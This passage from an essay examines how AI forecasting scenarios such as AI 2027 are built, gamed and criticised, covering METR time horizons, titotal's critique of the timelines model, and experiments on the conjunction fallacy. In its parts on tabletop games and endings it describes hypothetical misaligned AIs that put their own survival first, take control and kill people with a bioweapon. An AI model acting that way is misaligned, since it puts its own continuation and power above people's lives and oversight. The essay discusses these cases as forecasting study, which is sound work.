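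METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. That is well above 3.3 hours and somewhat above 8, and implies a doubling about every 3.3 months. But the comparison is rough. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a statistical fit that stops the curve from following the data too closely. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so it also changed the growth rate. Without it, the doubling time would have seemed to be about 3.1 months.

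Other problems are harder to correct. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these, estimating the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, a few months older than Opus 4.6, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that AIs had nearly outgrown even this larger set. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original set for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the measurements are too noisy to show how far ahead of the trend Opus 4.6 was.

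Even so, the evidence counts against the seven-month rate, which could be right only if METR's estimate were off by a factor of more than three. The evidence isn't precise enough to show whether the horizon was doubling every four months or every three. The horizon is also weak evidence of reliability. Opus 4.6 could complete tasks 80% of the time only if they were about an hour long or shorter, so a chapter in which companies leave it unsupervised for days would need more support than the 12-hour figure.

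A writer updating the story in early 2026 should have restarted from 12 hours instead of extending the old line. From there, the horizon reaches 64 hours around the end of 2026 if it doubles every four months, and in July 2027 if it doubles every seven. This puts the two stories about seven months apart instead of eighteen.

People who know a trend well can still be too cautious about forecasting a departure from it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the end of 2026, when the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. Its author raised the guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently, and a month later thought this was much too low. Writing a paragraph or two of the next chapter at each growth rate would have shown how much depended on that adjustment.

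### The first period and the next

The first period of *AI 2027* runs to mid-2025, a few months after publication. In it, AI agents can order a burrito or fill in a spreadsheet but often bungle the job. The best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies still find uses for them. A first period this close to the present lets readers check early whether the writers understand the current state of the technology.

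The writers then treat the first period as settled. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) describes writing a history of 2022, conditioning on it, and then writing 2023. Conditioning on 2022 means assuming that everything in that chapter has happened, including the parts the writer doubts. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he told Collier (2026) that he was guessing a plausible continuation of each year.

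Kokotajlo works forwards because, he argues, the writers of most stories pick an ending and then arrange events to reach it. Writing forwards makes this harder, but the writer sometimes gets stuck. Kokotajlo admits in the 2021 post that he often found a step implausible, could think of nothing better, and moved on. Writers who do this should mark the weak steps, since everything afterwards depends on them.

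Before starting a new period, the writers go through the actors one by one. Questions in the workshop template include who will learn that a company has built AGI, how they will find out, what they will do about it, and whether anyone will steal the AGI. It helps to note each actor's knowledge, goals and resources. If an AI company reaches a 64-hour horizon and keeps the model private, its customers may not know, a rival may have heard rumours from former staff, and a government may know only what the company has chosen to report. Because they know different things, these actors would respond differently even if they all had the same goal.

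A writer can easily lose track of an actor that drops out of the story for a few chapters. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, ends each period with a diagram of the AI race. A simple table could also help a writer notice when an actor such as China hasn't been mentioned for months.

### Playing the hard parts

AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the set format of the tabletop exercises that Kokotajlo's group ran between bouts of writing. Eight to fourteen people play for four hours. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen its weights. The group chose this date because it is the last point in the story that they feel is close to a robust prediction. After it, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

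In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one of these games. A dozen people played roles including the US president and his chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. A facilitator guided them through 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months, while AI improved at the pace of the scenario. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The resulting AI was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity. The dice are useful because writers who worry about misaligned AI would otherwise be tempted to make it misaligned every time.

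A writer who controls every character tends to give each one only the moves the plot needs. In a game, the person playing China can spend four hours thinking about what China wants, and may do something the writer would never have planned. For example, a player came up with the lie detector that changed the treaty talks.

The organisers can also change one actor to see how the outcome changes. In one game, the American government was more alarmed about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be. It secured a pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was alarmed and competent, but it had much less computing power and influence to bargain with. It could not even get Brazil to support its proposal, and the AIs won easily. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly, and two games prove very little. But they give anyone writing a treaty into a scenario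 a good reason to work out what the country proposing it can offer the others.

Rules can stop players from doing everything at once. An older AI game, Intelligence Rising, had no structure until mid-2019, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Its developers then tried giving each organisation a limited supply of AI "talent" every turn. Players had to divide it between research and products, so a company that pursued a distant breakthrough had fewer people working on things it could sell, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). A writer can apply the same rule to a scenario. If OpenBrain moves its best researchers to safety work in March, they shouldn't also be training a new model in April.

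Games can also serve other purposes. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that its centre for the geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of games, mainly to prepare policymakers and others for a crisis. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, says that the organisers survey players before and after each game. A group writing a scenario could easily do the same to find out which events changed the players' minds.

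Games are least reliable for the strangest parts of the story. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would think of better plans than his. The facilitator has to decide within minutes whether a clever plan works, and that decision may matter more than anything the players did. How often an event happens across the games also doesn't give its probability. The AI Futures Project reports that cyberattacks happen in all of its games, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few, but those results depend on who played and on a starting position in which China has already stolen the AI.

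The group also counts its games inconsistently. The front page of *AI 2027* says that about 25 games informed the scenario, while the About page says "more than a dozen" and gives a total of over 30. Some of those 30 may have taken place after the text was finished.

### Endings and branches

Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they wrote the first ending, in which the race continues and humanity loses, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote the "slowdown" ending, which took several attempts, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

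They therefore reached the first ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, but for the second they knew roughly where they wanted to end up and had to find a way there, which is the backwards method Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021. The second ending can still be plausible, and the several attempts suggest that the group didn't accept the first route it found. But the website's presenting the endings side by side doesn't mean the group considered them equally likely.

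A branch works best at a point where an actor could reasonably choose either option and the choice changes what happens afterwards. The writers should keep everything before that point the same in both branches. If the hopeful branch also has a wiser president or an AI that is easier to control, readers can't tell which difference led to the better outcome. Outsiders can write branches too. David Abecassis, who had given the group early ideas and comments, wrote an alternative branch for *AI 2027*.

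### Critics and the second draft

Kokotajlo's group finished a complete first version of the main story, then scrapped it and started again. Starting again can be worthwhile because an ending often depends on events that should have begun much earlier. If a company needs an enormous data centre in 2027, somebody has to order the electrical equipment in 2025. A writer who discovers this late can patch the old chapter, but rewriting the story with the order in the right place also shows what else the order changes.

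Kokotajlo and Lifland worked alone for a couple of months before others joined. In December 2024 they wrote the draft that became *AI 2027*, then sent it out for several rounds of comments. More than 100 people commented in the largest round, at the end of that month. The group spent the next couple of months dealing with the comments and building the website.

General questions such as "Is this realistic?" tend to get general answers. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gives examples of more specific criticism. One is "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" In another, a critic asks why and how twenty nations in a story would promise one another not to build a certain kind of AI. The writer then revises the story, and the critics read it again. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project applied similar questions to policy proposals.

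At the five-stage workshop, participants read one another's scenarios in groups of three. They estimated when they would expect superintelligence if they had seen a colleague's scenario come true up to a given stage. If the estimate changes sharply after stage three, for example, the group knows to discuss that stage. But Dean and his colleague dropped these estimates from their own version of the workshop and thought that improved it. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the original workshop's feedback form thought it was a good use of their time, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion.

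After publication, the *AI 2027* group offered to pay for criticism. It promised $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast in a way that would have substantially altered the story, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It makes sense to pay more for a scenario than for an error, because a good scenario can show that a whole chapter should have gone differently, while a wrong number is easy to fix.

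### Building a set instead

A planner who wants several scenarios first has to decide how they will differ. The simplest method is a 2×2 grid. The planner lists the factors that could shape the future, picks the two that are most uncertain and matter most, and gives each two values, which produces four scenarios.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis. The two factors are whether the oil producers act together and whether the Middle East stays at peace. In one scenario, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the united producers impose an embargo. In another, the producers fall out, peace holds, and the world economy grows. The researchers leave the other two combinations undeveloped because an analyst would learn less from them.

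A grid is quick to make and easy to remember, but its usefulness depends on the two factors chosen. Wack's first four scenarios for Shell came from such a grid, and it might have been useful if his team had started with the producers' motives. An AI planner who picks the speed of progress and the number of leading companies must also decide how to handle China, open models and misaligned AI, which the grid leaves out.

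Morphological analysis can handle more factors. The planner lists the possible states of each factor, combines them in every way, and discards the combinations that make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used this method for its AI scenarios. Its team started with 25 factors that could change important decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash, for example, because backlash would mainly matter by making a treaty or a slowdown more likely, and the scenarios already covered both. It dropped job losses because they would largely follow from what AI could do.

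CFG gave each of the nine factors two states, which makes 2⁹, or 512, combinations. That is too many scenarios to read, so the team looked for pairs and triplets of states that were implausible together. Ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. CFG ruled out combinations with a US-China arms race but no AI that could automate AI research, because it thought neither government would otherwise make AI such a high priority. Together, CFG's four example exclusions would leave 210 combinations.

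Some of these exclusions are debatable. CFG ruled out futures in which, without a treaty, one developer is a year ahead of everyone else while the United States is less than a year ahead of China. That combination is impossible if the leading developer is American, but possible under CFG's definitions if it is Chinese, so the exclusion also removes a future in which China is far ahead. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the alternative is unlikely. That is a sensible way to choose what to prepare for, but readers who took the scenarios as a guide to what is likely would be too pessimistic about open models.

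CFG's team then grouped what remained into about ten stories, partly because it thought readers could not handle many more. CFG's *The future of AI* introduces the five published scenarios with just two variables, the speed of progress and the concentration of control, so most readers see something like a 2×2 grid, although much more went into the scenarios.

Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that morphological analysis produces an end state but not the events that lead to it. CFG still had to write its scenarios year by year, much as Kokotajlo did. Several of them share the same opening until an event sets them apart. Their trends also differ. The computing used in the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in "Plateau" and 3.5 in "Take-off", and growth slows in both as electricity, chips and data run short.

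None of CFG's 20 outside experts worked for an AI company, because the team wanted them to be free of commercial interests. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, invited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to its games. Company researchers know more about what is coming, but they may have reasons to present it in a certain way, so it would be best to consult both groups and record who suggested what. CFG's team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but its experts suggested that it might settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings.

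### Faults in a draft

A draft that relies on trends often has AI improving a little every quarter while nothing else happens, but real periods usually contain surprises. In the eight months CFG spent building its scenarios, the team made changes in response to Donald Trump's campaign to return to the White House and the release of strong Chinese models from DeepSeek. Some of its scenarios also include breaks in trend, such as an invasion of Taiwan that disrupts the supply of chips. Writers can check a draft by listing the main surprises of the past year and seeing whether their next year contains anything comparable. Any surprise they add will probably be the wrong one, but adding it makes them work out how the other actors would cope with a shock.

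Passive actors are harder for the writer to notice because they don't appear on the page. A company might announce that it can replace most of its researchers, and three chapters later no parliament has held a hearing and no union has called a strike. For each period, the writers can explain in a sentence why each important actor holds back. Similarly, when a CFG scenario did not include powerful open models, its team explained why.

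Other details are guesses with no research behind them. Jasmine Sun noticed that none of the five *AI 2027* supplements covers politics. Kokotajlo told her that in an early draft, SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, passed. The bill never became law, and the published scenario has almost no meaningful regulation, which he describes as reading the tea leaves. To keep such guesses from passing for research, the writers can label each claim in their working draft as a measurement, an extrapolation, an expert's opinion, an idea from a game, or a guess. A guess about who wins an election can stay if the rest of the story would go the same way under another winner. Otherwise, the writers should research the question further or add a branch there.

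## How probable the finished story is

A scenario comes true as written only if every event in it happens, so even a good one is improbable. The chain rule of probability shows by how much. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where P(B given A) is the chance of B in a world where A has already happened. A third event adds another factor, its chance given both A and B, and so on. Suppose a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it. Most people would call every one of those steps likely, but the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% a step it is 35%, and at 70% it is under 3%. Adding a detail can never raise the total, although many readers feel that it does, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

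A low overall probability is no reason to discard a scenario, because any equally detailed alternative is also improbable. Planners mostly need the probability of the few claims their plan relies on, which is higher than the probability of the whole story.

### Steps that depend on one another

People often multiply the probabilities of a story's steps without adjusting the later ones for what the earlier ones imply. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI automates coding by the end of 2027, and a 30% chance that superintelligence follows such automation within a year, whenever it happens. Multiplying gives 7.5%. But the two events share causes. As Lifland explained to Filan, if AI automates coding soon, that suggests it took relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, so superintelligence probably doesn't require much more. If this reasoning raises her 30% to 60%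 in the worlds where automation comes early, the chance of both events doubles to 15%.

Dependence between events can also lower the probability of the whole story. A company that loses its model weights to a thief will probably tighten its security, so if a story includes two such thefts, the second needs a lower probability. Writers who work forwards and treat each finished period as settled already consider how likely each event is given the earlier ones, so they only have to write down the probability.

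### Other routes to the same place

The chain rule gives the chance of one route. A conclusion may have several, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the theft of the weights in *AI 2027* has a 60% chance, and that a reckless race between the United States and China has an 80% chance if the theft happens and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The story's route, theft and then race, has a 48% chance. A race by any route has a 68% chance, because worlds without a theft add another 20 percentage points. If the theft never happens, a reader should lower the chance of a race from 68% to 50%, but not dismiss it.

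The "race" ending of *AI 2027* contains both kinds of step. In it, the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. Lifland told Filan that the group thought the AIs' victory was overdetermined once misaligned AIs were running everything and people deferred to them, so an implausible bioweapon would not be a serious flaw in the story. The killing, which many readers will remember above everything else, is a weaker step. Even assuming that misaligned AIs had won, Lifland gives less than a 50% chance that they would kill all humans, since keeping people alive would take few resources. He recalls that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

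### Why the likeliest step can be the wrong one

Lifland pointed out that choosing the most probable event at every step can produce a story that is probably wrong. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't. But the chance of going three years without such an event is 0.97³⁶, or 33%, so a story in which nothing strange happens is wrong about two times in three. This is another reason to add the surprises that a draft usually lacks. Lifland thinks his group probably included too few, though he adds that each one gives critics something to single out.

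### Modal and median dates

A similar problem affects dates. The modal date is the most likely one, and the median date is the one by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. They are the same if the distribution is symmetrical, but forecasts of new technology usually aren't symmetrical, because the technology can't arrive before today but might take many decades.

Forecasters often represent this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. It has two parameters, the median m and the spread σ. The mode is m × e^(−σ²), and the chance that the event has happened by the mode is Φ(−σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a median of 5 years and a σ of 0.8, the mode is 5 × e^(−0.64), or about 2.6 years, and the chance of arrival by then is Φ(−0.8), or 21%. Even the 12 months centred on the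 mode have only a 14% chance of containing the event, and there is a 19% chance that it will take more than ten years.

The gap between the two dates depends on how unsure the forecaster is:

| Spread (σ), with a median of 5 years | Mode | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.3 years | 34% |
| 0.8 | 2.6 years | 21% |
| 1.2 | 1.2 years | 12% |

If a forecaster becomes less certain but keeps the same median, her most likely (modal) date moves earlier. An early modal date can therefore reflect uncertainty as much as a belief that the technology will arrive soon, and it can mislead readers who don't also see the median.

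The gap grows when a story has several stages. Suppose two independent stages each have a median of 5 years and a σ of 0.8. If each takes its most likely length, the story ends at 5.3 years, but the chance that both are finished by then is about 9%. Adding the medians gives 10 years, but the median for the total is more than 11. Lifland gave Filan an example from his own forecasts. His median was 2032 for AI that fully automates coding and 2035 for AI that beats top experts at practically every mental task, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years, not three.

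### The year in the title

When the *AI 2027* group began its first draft in January 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year for AGI. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because of a model Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. Lifland's own median at publication was 2031. The group kept the story in 2027, which its members still considered one of the most likely years. Lifland told Filan that moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

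On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 was the single year they had thought most likely, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. They should have included this from the start, because a reader who treats 2027 as an even bet will plan differently from one who treats it as the peak of a wide distribution.

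Newspapers still confused the mode with the median. AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and others had compared its old modal year, 2027, with a later forecast based on medians. Comparing 2027 with a new median of 2030 suggests a delay of three years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two. The group admitted that its old medians and new modes had not been easy to find.

### What titotal found in the model

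The date is based on a model in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every engineer. The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the length of task Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time, and doubles this every 4.5 months until it reaches a threshold. Jurkovic set the threshold at tasks that take a person a month and a half, and Lifland at ten years. They ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the uncertain quantities from lognormal distributions.

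A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the equations and the code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), he directed his main objection at the "superexponential" version of the curve, to which Lifland had given a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%. In this version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

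The total stays below 45 months however large n is, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts and whatever the threshold. If a working year has 2,000 hours, it takes about 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold and about 16 to get to Lifland's. Lifland's would take more than two years longer to reach if every doubling took the same time, but it takes less than eight months longer when each doubling is faster than the last. Their large disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder must be therefore hardly affects the date.

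A Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's median moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still in mid-2026. So the model would have put the most likely date early even if AI in 2025 had been able to do practically nothing. That makes the claim that 2027 was one of the most likely years much less impressive.

Lifland argues that growth in the time horizon must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. In titotal's view, the opposite may be true of language models, because they learn from examples and far more examples exist of short tasks. Even if Lifland is right, his argument doesn't show when the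 acceleration begins or why each doubling should be 10% shorter rather than 3% or 20%. Lifland and Jurkovic had treated the 10% as certain, but Lifland gave it a range in an update. He told Filan that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape may be the method's biggest limitation.

The supposedly exponential curve also grew faster than an exponential, because Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI would speed up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder and applied this speedup to every curve. When titotal ran their formula backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

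In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in this part of the code. They had meant to interpolate the amount by which the research multiplier exceeds 1, which is 0.1 for a multiplier of 1.1, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. In their example, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, when it should have given 1.87. The bug shifted their median by about nine months. The intended formula can never fall below 1, so it would also have prevented the implausibly slow past progress that titotal had noticed.

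Their second and preferred method began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. They fitted a curve to past scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. But titotal found that the code never used the curve and instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had supplied by judgement. He first called the write-up false on this point, then apologised when he found the ranges in one of its tables, though he still thought it misled readers.

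He also found that a graph in the scenario, which Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as new AI models came out, did not come from the forecasting model. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland compared the graph with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that it was not representative. This error arguably did more harm than the bug, because people were using the graph to judge whether events were following the forecast.

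Finally, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. One reaches Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026, another in 2031, and another never does. He endorsed none of them. He argued that 11 data points were too few to show which curve was right, so forecasters had to rely on their assumptions to choose one.

### The reply, and what the story lost

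Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo in a comment under titotal's critique. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, promised to correct the graph, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and agreed that they should have explained the "exponential" case and the RE-Bench forecasts more clearly. They defended including important factors despite a lack of data, and using judgement to adjust a fitted curve. They called their model the best available and said that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility, to which an updated version still gave a 25–40% chance. Lifland added that even someone certain that growth had no built-in acceleration would get a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, if they accepted the rest of the model.

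Outsiders divided along similar lines. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal for the substance of his critique but objects that he demands too close a fit with past data in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, because that kind of growth looked suspicious.

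On the equations, titotal was mostly right, and the errors in them mattered. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move the group's overall median much, then corrected himself to say it plausibly would. By the end of the year, AI Futures Project had replaced the old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed smaller research speed-ups beforehand. On the wider question, Lifland has a point that someone who must decide now can't wait for better data. But forecasters should say when a forecast rests on judgement, and the disclaimer to that effect on Lifland and Jurkovic's page dates from December 2025.

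The story depended on the timelines model less than many readers assumed. Lifland told Filan that the group used its forecasts of computing power and AI goals in the scenario, but that the timelines forecast came later and mainly explained reasoning the group already had. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median. Refuting the model therefore doesn't refute the story, but the model's simulations also gave readers no evidence for 2027 independent of Kokotajlo's judgement. According to Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the professional forecasters from FutureSearch who contributed to the timelines forecast had a median of 2033 for a superhuman coder, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

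How much this matters depends on the plan. A ministry working out how to respond when a company automates its own research can use the story whether that happens in 2027 or 2033. Someone who empties a pension or drops out of university because of the date has relied on the story's weakest part. titotal worried about readers like this and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about how AI develops.

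### Labelling a scenario

Writers can prevent much of this confusion by labelling the scenario before they publish it. They should state the conclusion they want readers to draw, then mark the assumptions it depends on. If a claim could prove false and the conclusion would then hold only by another route, they should describe that route too.

Next, they assign probabilities to the story's broad features, such as "a company automates coding by the end of 2027", but not to details like the model's name or the month of its release. Each probability should be conditional on the features before it. Each author should write down their own probabilities before seeing the others', because an average can hide a disagreement as wide as one author forecasting 2028 and another 2033.

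Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps is a useful check on how likely the whole story is. Suppose the writers give 30% to automated coding by the end of 2027, 50% to superintelligence within a year of that, and 60% to its being misaligned, given the other two. The story then has a 9% chance of happening on those dates. The writers may well give a much higher chance to misaligned superintelligence at some point, and if that is the conclusion they care about, they should print both figures.

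Everything else they mark as illustration. A few of these details may deserve a rough number anyway, to show how little weight they can bear. For *AI 2027*, some of the labels might look like this, using what Lifland told Filan and the medians at publication:

| Claim in the story | Label | What to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| A company has a superhuman coder in early 2027 | Load-bearing for any plan with a deadline | Medians: 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland), 2033 (FutureSearch) |
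| Superintelligence follows within a year | Load-bearing for plans that need time to react | Lifland's later median: two years, with a 20% chance of more than ten |
| The AIs come to value power for its own sake | Illustration | Perhaps 10–20% |
| The AIs, once in control, kill everyone | Load-bearing for claims about extinction | Close to 50% for many of the authors |
| They wait until 2030 to do it | Illustration | No strong view on the timing |
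| Vance wins the 2028 election | Illustration | Best guess, with little behind it |

The date needs the most prominent label. If the title contains the modal year, the median should appear directly below it. In April 2025 that line could have read: "Most likely year for AGI: 2027. Even odds by 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2031 (Lifland)." An 80% interval would also help. When the authors revise their forecasts, they should add the new mode and median with a date and leave the old ones visible, so that a journalist can compare the new median with the old median.

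## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

Writers can't control how a scenario affects people's judgement, however carefully they label it. Psychologists and management researchers have run experiments on this effect since the early 1980s, mostly with students but sometimes with professional forecasters and planners. They measured three outcomes, which people who recommend scenarios often treat as one, even though evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The first is accuracy, or how close people's forecasts come to what happens. The second is confidence, which can rise or fall regardless of how good the forecasts are. The third is willingness to choose a plan that can be changed later.

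### How detail makes a story convincing

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the conjunction fallacy with a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When they left out the description and said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two correctly.

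Some psychologists think people answer this way because of how they understand the question, for example by taking "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried a bet that did not mention probability. Students would win $25 if the sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which makes it less likely but more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

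When people forecast, they can judge a specific scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that deadly. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake.

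Professional forecasters did no better. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of whom were professional analysts and many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The effect was smaller for a 30% drop in American oil consumption, which got 0.22% alone and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic price rise. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people who read about such a large drop would think of a price rise anyway.

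Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody could notice the contradiction. People who read scenarios usually see only one version too. A reader of *AI 2027* sees a story in which China steals the weights and an arms race gets worse, but not a matching story without the theft.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen, and that the first estimate then raises the second. A reader who feels sure that a theft would lead to a race may therefore overestimate the chance that both will happen.

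The two psychologists had described a related habit, the simulation heuristic, in a 1982 book chapter that MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* recommends to managers. People who use it judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine how it would come about. Scenario writers do this imagining for their readers, which makes the ending easier to picture but no more likely.

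A related mistake can distort forecasts of when a technology will arrive. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who estimate probabilities from scenarios will judge an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps to be more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Fast progress in AI is easy to tell as a simple story in which each model helps build the next. A delay could come from a war, an electricity shortage, a court ruling or a failed training run, but drafts tend to leave out such surprises because each is unlikely on its own.

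Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. In the original version, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. That share fell to 31% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when they gave numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages. With both changes, 11% made the mistake.

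Scenario writers could likewise ask their reviewers to imagine 100 ways the next five years might go and say in how many someone steals the weights, in how many there is a race, and in how many both happen. This may work less well for imagined futures than for men in a survey, but it takes only a few minutes. Tversky and Kahneman note that they designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't estimate how often people make the mistake elsewhere.

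### Confidence

Planners often recommend several scenarios because imagining different futures should make people less sure of any one forecast. Schoemaker tested this in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that his participants were MBA students who forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave a range around each forecast and widened it after using scenarios. Schoemaker thought scenarios might use one bias to counteract another. A detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely than it is, so people who are normally overconfident widen their ranges to include it.

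In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), Kuhn and Sniezek had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none. The students then made forecasts for the next fifty years of things like the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who had read any scenario were more confident than those who had read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make students less confident than reading one.

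Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker did not, so his students might have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question for longer. His students also knew more about their topics. A third possibility is that the two experiments measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished people's confidence in a forecast from their uncertainty about the quantity being forecast, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. A manager can feel surer of her forecast because she has reasons for it, and still give a wider range.

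Other experiments offer little support for using scenarios to reduce overconfidence. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes a 1987 experiment in which Schnaars and Topol gave people an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario. The participants became more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. In 2013, Önkal and colleagues found that scenarios increased confidence even when people gave ranges instead of single figures, which makes it harder to attribute the whole disagreement between experiments to the choice of measure.

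*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications of worst and best case scenarios* found that people made more extreme forecasts from a scenario, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen the opposite scenario. A best case apparently looks better next to a worst case. A planner who presents both scenarios to show how uncertain the future is may therefore get two forecasts that are further apart, each held with more confidence.

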